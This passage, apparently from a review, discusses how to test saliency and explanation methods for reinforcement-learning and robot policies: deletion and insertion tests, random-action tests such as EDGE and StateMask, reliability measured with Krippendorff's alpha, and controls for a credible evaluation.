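The choice of fill affected the ranking of blocks less than it affected the ranking of saliency methods in the Atari benchmark. Kim and Park repeated the scoring with gray, blurred and noisy images in place of the average image. Between pairs of fills, the rank correlation of block scores was 0.73 to 0.82, and the top three blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%. One reason may be that replacing a whole camera view for a whole phase removes most of its information whatever the fill. Another possible reason is that the fills differ only for the cameras, while the replacements for the arm state and the instruction stay the same, so about half of the blocks are treated identically. The sizes of the scores did change with the fill. Kim and Park acknowledge that off-distribution inputs may be part of the cause, so they rely on the order of the blocks.

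The experiment covers one policy in one simulated benchmark, and Kim and Park stress that the phases come from a single successful run per task. They suggest repeating the work with other reference runs, failed runs, other policies and real robots, and using less computation. The phase boundaries also stay at the same time steps in every re-run. If losing a camera slows the arm, a block that covered the grasp in the reference run may cover the approach in the re-run.

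### When later input makes up for an early loss

A policy that keeps receiving new input can recover from a deletion. Kim and Park looked for this in pairs of blocks from different phases. Write $V$ for the success rate. The recovery due to the later block is

$$\big[V_{\text{early gone}}-V_{\text{both gone}}\big]-\big[V_{\text{intact}}-V_{\text{late gone}}\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the late block raises the success rate when the early block is missing, and the second is how much it does so when the early block is present. Suppose the robot succeeds in 95% of runs with both blocks intact, 90% without the early block, 92% without the late block and 30% without either. The late block then raises the success rate by 0.60 when the early block is missing and by 0.03 when it is present, so the recovery is 0.57. Kim and Park count a pair as functional recovery when the first bracket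 and the whole expression are both positive and losing the early block had pushed the arm off its original path.

Among pairs whose inputs looked redundant, 81.3% showed functional recovery, compared with 18.8% of control pairs whose inputs hardly interacted. Only 29 redundant pairs qualified, so the 95% interval is wide (64.6% to 95.8%). The high rate is also partly a result of selection. Kim and Park chose these pairs because the later block added more when the earlier one was missing, which is nearly the definition of functional recovery, and they warn against treating the high rate as an independent finding.

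In 62.5% of cases, the robot recovered its success without returning to its original path. The average distance between the arm and its reference position grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres in the redundant pairs. Some of this increase may be due to delay, since the comparison matches positions at the same time step. In the control pairs, the arm moved back towards its original path in half of the cases, usually without the robot recovering its success.

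In the example with the 95% success rate, deleting the early block and then the late one gives success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, and the reverse order gives 0.95, 0.92 and 0.30. Whichever block is deleted second appears to cause the collapse. Testers who delete only one stretch at a time would conclude that the policy needs neither. If they judged deletions by how much the arm's movements differ from the original run, they would count the early deletion as very damaging, although the robot still does its job. Testers therefore have to delete pairs of stretches as well as single ones, and decide whether the map should explain the arm's path or the task's result.

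The scene itself can compensate for a deleted input. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) studied why two robot policies stop responding to a changed instruction a few decisions into a task. One pair of tasks started from identical scenes. After ten steps, a simple classifier could tell which task the robot was doing from the policies' image features alone, without the instruction, with accuracies of 96% and 100%. By then the instruction added almost nothing to what the cameras showed. However, the policies' attention to the instruction stayed between 0.92 and 1.20 times its starting value, so a map based on attention would still have marked the instruction as important. Deleting the instruction at that point should do little harm, but deleting it at the start could make the robot do the wrong task.

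### Random actions at critical steps

Related methods score each time step of an episode by its effect on the final reward. Researchers test these scores by changing the agent's actions, rather than its observations, at the top-scored steps.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, train a separate model to predict the final reward from recorded episodes and take the importance of each step from that model's weights. Their test first collects the top-scored steps of an episode, say the top 10%, and finds the longest unbroken run among them. It replays the recorded actions up to the start of that run, takes random actions until the run ends, and then lets the agent finish the game. If $d$ is the change in final reward, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the run and $L$ the length of the episode, the fidelity score is

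$$F=\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}-\log\frac{l}{L}$$

Higher is better in this version of the score, while Guo and colleagues use the opposite sign. In an episode of 200 steps, a run of 10 steps that loses half of the possible reward scores log(0.5/0.05) = 2.3, while a run of 40 steps that loses 80% scores log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. The score therefore measures damage per step rather than total damage. It is also based only on each method's longest cluster, so a method that scatters its top steps may be tested on a single step. Because the score uses an absolute value, it also increases when random actions improve the result. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem of clusters by sliding a window of fixed length along the episode and testing the stretch with the highest average importance.

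*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) finds the important steps by training a second network that decides, at each step, whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The network learns to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the expected return close to the original, so the steps it leaves alone are the important ones. In Pong, it leaves the agent in control when the ball approaches the agent's paddle and replaces its actions when the ball flies towards the opponent.

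Two of the compared methods rely on value estimates. Value-max ranks steps by the state value, and LazyMDP ranks them by how far the best Q-value exceeds the average. The table shows the drop in the agent's win rate, in percentage points over 500 games, when random actions replaced its own at the top-ranked steps.

| Game | Steps changed | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
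| Pong | 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | **84.9** |
| Pong | 30% | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 | **86.9** |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10% | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | **35.9** |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30% | 11.7 | **61.9** | **61.9** | **61.9** |
| StarCraft II | 10% | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | **83.0** |
| StarCraft II | 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Value-max hardly harmed the Pong agent at a 10% budget, probably because the state value is highest just after the agent has hit a winning shot, when its actions no longer matter. The state value is therefore also a poor guide to which moments in an episode matter for decisions. At 30%, most methods do about the same damage in You-Shall-Not-Pass and StarCraft II because the agent's performance can't fall much further, so only small budgets separate the methods.

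StateMask learned its scores by inserting random actions, so a test that inserts random actions favours it. The comparison also lacks a control with randomly chosen steps. The 2024 follow-up, *RICE*, includes such a control in a different experiment, where agents resume training partly from the states that an explanation marks as critical. Randomly chosen states gave 86% of the best explanation's improvement for a simulated hopping robot but only 21% for a driving agent, so how much an explanation adds appears to depend on the task. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may also miss steps that matter when one helps the agent and another hurts it, because randomising both can leave the total reward unchanged.

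Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, extend the idea to several agents that share what they learn about critical steps. Random actions at the steps their method marked lowered the reward by 15.0% to 16.2% across four games, compared with 10.1% to 14.9% for StateMask, EDGE, LazyMDP and Value-max. By their stated criterion, a larger drop means a better explanation, so the result favours MAGIC-MASK. Yet in the same passage they credit it with the "smallest degradation", which contradicts both the criterion and the numbers. A more serious problem is that MAGIC-MASK is part of the agents' training, and its agents earned higher rewards than the others before any perturbation. The drops therefore come from different policies and are weak evidence about which method best explains a given policy.

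### Changing what the agent does and what it sees

A random-action test supports the claim that it matters what the agent does at a certain moment. An input-deletion test supports the claim that the agent needs what it sees at that moment. These often coincide, but not always:

| Moment | Random action | Deleted input |
|---|---|---|
| Ball far away, paddle free to move | harmless | harmless |
| Ball about to land, paddle must move left | costly | costly |
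| Ball about to land on a paddle already in place, and the policy stays still on a blank screen | costly | harmless |
| Robot with a memory sees its instruction once, before it has to move | harmless | costly |

In the third row, the right action matters, but the policy would choose it whatever the screen showed, so a saliency map that marks nothing on the screen could be faithful even though the moment is critical. In the last row, the robot's movements don't matter yet, but what it observes now will determine its movements later. Guo and colleagues separate these effects in their test. When the agent has a recurrent layer, they keep feeding it the real observations during the random actions, so its memory stays intact.

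Random actions need no fill value. The game draws every screen after the change, so the agent sees only situations that can occur, though it may rarely have reached some of them in training. But a random action is usually a poor guide to what the agent would do with damaged input. In the second Breakout example, the deletion lowered the probability of the right move to 0.85. If the agent had three actions, a random choice would lower it to 0.33, and the agent would lose about six times as many points.

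A tester could combine the two tests by using random actions to find the moments when a mistake would greatly lower the score, and then deleting pixels from single stacks only at those moments. This would avoid using most of the computing time on screens where no deletion can change the score. It would still miss moments like the one in the last row of the table, so testing a policy with a memory would also require deletions at randomly chosen moments.

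## Whether deletion scores are reliable

Anyone who uses a deletion test to choose a saliency method needs to know whether the test would pick the same method on other screens. Psychologists call this reliability and distinguish it from validity, which is whether a test measures what it should. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. If its readings jumped by ten kilograms from one minute to the next, it would be unreliable and therefore could not be valid either.

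The validity of deletion tests is hard to check because nobody has the true saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tried to make images with known true maps, but this worked only with very simple models. The results did not carry over to larger ones, so they tested reliability instead.

### Agreement between images

Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as an examiner who ranks the saliency methods, and measured how well the examiners agreed. Their statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

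$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance, and negative if they disagree systematically.

Suppose a deletion test on three Breakout screens ranks three methods as follows:

| | Relevance propagation | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM |
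|---|---|---|---|
| Screen 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Screen 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Screen 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The disagreement between two ranks is the square of their difference. It averages 0.44 over the nine pairs of ranks that share a column, and 1.5 over all pairs of ranks in the table. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70. If the order on screen 3 had been completely reversed, alpha would be −0.19.

Researchers often regard an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues calculated alpha for four saliency methods and an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. The network was a convolutional classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, and the test used 10,000 photographs of 1,024 pixels. The table shows alpha after 100 deletions, except in the last row, which is for a test that changes one pixel at a time. The numbers in brackets leave out the edge detector.

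| Test | Fill: average colour | Fill: random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.48 (0.37) | 0.22 (0.13) |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 (0.23) | 0.28 (0.28) |
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.09) |

The highest alpha, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and the edge detector raised it by consistently ranking near the bottom. With this many images, alpha nearly equals the average rank correlation between two images. At 0.48, a method's rank among the five typically differs by 1.4 places between two images, compared with 2 if the rankings were random.

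The average scores also depended on the fill and the order of deletion. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradients multiplied by the input scored best with the average colour as the fill. DeepSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, scored best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, the ranking was nearly reversed, with the edge detector among the best and gradients multiplied by the input last. An edge detector ranks large areas of even colour as least relevant, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little. On an Atari screen, a map that ranks pixels by brightness would benefit in the same way.

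Alpha can be low even when the individual scores are right, because one method may really be more faithful on some images and less faithful on others. Occlusion, for instance, fails mainly where two objects can stand in for each other. Averages over 10,000 images were very precise, so the test could rank the methods overall for a given fill and order. But it could not predict which method would give the best map of the next image, which matters to someone who wants to explain one decision.

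### Later tests on image classifiers

Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) extended the check to 14 methods and eight datasets, with 256 images from each. Alpha was low for most tests, and insertion was among the least consistent on almost every dataset.

The same study found that deletion scores with different fills agreed well on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.87 between average colour and blur. This correlation was calculated across images, separately for each saliency method, so an image with a high score under one fill tends to have a high score under another. The ranking of the methods can still change with the fill, so the result is consistent with Picard and colleagues, who found that the fill changed the deletion rankings greatly.

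*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) was more favourable. It estimated how much of the drop in accuracy came from the damage itself, and found this error small enough to rank four methods when the test removed 20% or 40% of the input. The error grew considerably beyond 40%, which is a good reason to report the early part of a deletion curve separately.

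Part of the unreliability comes from the network. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained classifiers on both damaged and normal images, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence. Alpha rose by an average of 0.07 over eight tests and five datasets, but it rose from 0.07 to 0.36 on one test with car photographs and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 on another. The average gain supports the view that unfamiliar inputs cause some of the disagreement, but it is too small to suggest that they cause most of it.

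#### Four fills for breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They used 116 scans and removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and the fourth, attention masking, made the transformer skip the patch. The table shows the deletion scores of a random order and four of the saliency methods (lower is better). Rollout and Grad-SAM combine the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

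| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.346** | 0.327 | 0.342 | **0.336** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | **0.323** | **0.332** | **0.336** |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the fill that replaces the deleted input. The top two methods do change places, but their 95% intervals overlap under all four fills (0.304–0.342 and 0.311–0.342 for the darkest value, for example), so the data do not show which is better. The same two methods led under every fill, which is evidence that the ranking is partly stable.

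More seriously, the choice of fill affected how well the test could distinguish a saliency method from a random order. The best method beat a random order by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.009 with black, where HiResCAM did worse than random. The black fill was a value far outside the range of real scans, but black is an ordinary value on an Atari screen, so the darkest-value column is the closer comparison. Most Atari agents use convolutional networks, which don't allow attention masking.

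### Reliable tests of the wrong thing

A test can be reliable and still reward bad maps. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, built mosaics of four photographs and measured how much of a map's positive score fell on the photographs of the right class. Alpha reached 0.88 on a set of cats and sports cars, but they point out that a map marking a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score. Picard and colleagues' stable insertion rankings have a similar weakness, since most of the insertion score came from images unlike any in training.

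Researchers also disagree about what a valid test should measure. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) examines a linear model with two inputs, one containing a signal plus noise and the other containing only related noise. The model subtracts the second input to remove noise from the first, so a deletion test credits the second input even though it contains no information about the answer by itself. That credit is right if the map should show what the model uses, but wrong if it should show where the evidence for the answer lies. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) adds that such tests measure a mix of a map's correctness, compactness and completeness. Two maps can therefore get the same score for different reasons.

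### A video study that dropped deletion

The closest evidence for frame stacks comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*. They ran deletion and insertion tests on 16-frame clips from three datasets, with a convolutional network and a recurrent one. For each pair of clips, they calculated the rank correlation between the rankings of five saliency methods on the two clips. They averaged the correlations, giving more weight to clips on which more of the methods beat a random map. The 0.65 threshold for Krippendorff's alpha does not apply to this average, which is a different measure that they also call alpha.

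Deletion was much less reliable than insertion by this measure. In one comparison, random maps got a better average deletion score than Grad-CAM. Li and colleagues therefore dropped deletion and compared methods by insertion alone.

Their explanation is that scattered holes act as adversarial inputs, which mislead a network without hiding much. In one example, deleting a random 20% of a clip's pixels left it easier for a person to recognise than deleting Grad-CAM's top 20%, but lowered the network's output more. Deleting regions of similar pixels instead of square patches made the deletion test slightly more reliable, which fits this explanation.

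However, their measure favours insertion. They assume that a real saliency map should beat a random one, so their measure would rate a test as less reliable if it correctly exposed a bad method. In an insertion test, a random map adds scattered pixels to a blank clip, which give the network almost no information, so nearly any real map beats it. With one network and dataset, random maps scored 0.21 on insertion and the real methods scored between 0.53 and 0.80.

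Insertion may also consistently reward smooth maps. Li and colleagues suggest that connected regions trigger the network's response sooner. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score for the convolutional network on Something-Something V2, at 0.54 against 0.39 for STEP, although its maps had only two time steps for 16 frames. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion tended to favour broader maps and ranked methods differently from deletion. The video result is therefore good evidence that deletion with scattered holes can mislead, but weak evidence that insertion is more valid.

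#### Redundant frames as a possible cause

Redundancy between frames could also produce this result, though Li and colleagues did not test it. If Grad-CAM gives its highest scores to one half of a clip, deleting the top 20% leaves the other half intact, and the network can still recognise the action from it. Deleting a random 20% damages every frame, so no clean view remains. The random map would then get the better deletion score even if Grad-CAM had marked the right objects.

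The policy that can work out the ball's path from any two of four frames shows why insertion would be less affected. Deleting the ball frame by frame and restoring it frame by frame both give a score of 0.74, which is poor for deletion but good for insertion.

A tester could check this hypothesis by deleting the same number of pixels from each frame as in the Grad-CAM test, but at random positions. If random deletion still beats Grad-CAM, the scattered holes within frames are a more likely cause than the redundancy between frames.

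### Extra noise in tests on policies

Tomsett and colleagues could ignore one kind of reliability, whether a repeated test gives the same score, because a fixed network always gives the same output for the same image. A one-step test on a recorded state is repeatable for the same reason, but a closed-loop test is not if the game or the policy involves chance. Sampling also causes problems in tests on policies that it does not cause with a collection of unrelated photographs.

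Recorded states are rarely independent. With a frame skip of four, 1,000 consecutive states cover 67 seconds of play, and neighbouring stacks share three of their four frames. The Atari benchmark of Huber and colleagues used 1,000 such states per game. If the correlation between the scores of states $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$, the number of independent states that would give an equally precise average is approximately

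$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.9$, this is 1,000 × 0.1/1.9, or about 53. With $\rho=0.98$, it is about 10. These correlations are illustrative, and a tester would have to estimate the real one from recorded play.

The number of independent states can change the conclusion. Suppose one map's deletion score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between states. If all 1,000 states were independent, the standard error would be 0.006, and the advantage would be more than three times as large. With only 53 independent states, the standard error would be 0.028, which is larger than the advantage.

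Gomez and Mouchère's results suggest that 53 is not many. For methods that perturb the input, the two researchers needed on average 70% of a set of 100 to 200 images to be 95% sure of picking the same winner as with the full set.

Spreading the states over more episodes increases the effective sample size. Suppose a tester takes 50 well-separated states from each of 20 episodes, and scores from the same episode have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 170. The episodes have to differ, though. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so a policy that always takes its best action will replay the same game unless the tester varies the start or adds randomness to the actions.

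A few states can also dominate an average of Q-values. Suppose a deletion lowers the Q-value by 1 in 950 states and by 50 in the other 50. Those 50 states account for 72% of the average drop, and if they are consecutive, they cover just over three seconds of play.

Closed-loop tests are imprecise when they use few episodes, as Helmboldt's erratic single-episode curves showed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests Atari agents on altered games, has a better evaluation design. It uses 30 episodes per condition and three training seeds, and reports the mean of the middle half of the scores with a 95% interval.

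Testing one agent on more episodes does not make up for testing only one agent, because the training seed can change what an agent relies on. Afifi trained four copies of each routing policy from different seeds and compared their gradient maps. Two copies agreed on the most important customer about half the time, and on the most important type of constraint between 63% and 99% of the time, depending on the policy. A deletion test that is reliable for one agent may therefore be a poor predictor of the result for another agent trained in the same way.

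### Controls for a credible test

Each of these problems calls for its own control:

| Control | Failure it catches | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, with patches of the same size and the same number per frame | The amount or pattern of damage causes the drop | Random deletion scores as well as the map |
| Map from a copy of the policy with random weights | The score rewards visible objects, whatever the policy has learned | This map scores nearly as well as the real one |
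| At least two fills | One fill produces misleading inputs | The ranking changes, or the lead over random disappears |
| Both deletion and insertion | Redundant frames, or a map that exploits one test | The map does well on only one test |
| Repeated episodes in closed loop | One lucky or unlucky game | The ranking changes between sets of episodes |
| Intervals clustered by episode or task | Near-copies pass for independent evidence | The interval for the difference includes zero |
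| Several training seeds | The result is peculiar to one network | The winner changes between agents |

The tester should choose the main fill before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the best one would favour whichever map suits that fill. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which tests explanations of an image classifier, chose the average colour as its main fill in advance. It then repeated the test with blur on the same 1,000 held-out images, without changing the maps.

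The random-weights control tests the map, but the deletion test is also worth running on the randomised policy itself, as Afifi did in the routing study, because damaging the input can change an untrained policy's decisions too.

Both maps should be scored on the same states, because some states are easy for every method. To get clustered intervals, the tester averages the difference between the two maps' scores within each episode, then resamples whole episodes with replacement and recalculates the overall average each time. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. If the test covers several tasks and the conclusion is meant to apply to new ones, the tester should resample tasks instead.

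*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* also recommends reporting the share of images on which one method beats the other. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs less compute, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images in most tests, but it lost on most images of handwritten digits. For policies, reporting this share also prevents a few states with huge Q-values from dominating the result.

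These controls can expose unreliable tests and some invalid ones, but a test that passes them all may still be invalid. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats deletion and insertion scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, because the scores depend on the fill, the regions and the order of removal. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) similarly advises against using faithfulness scores as the only criterion.
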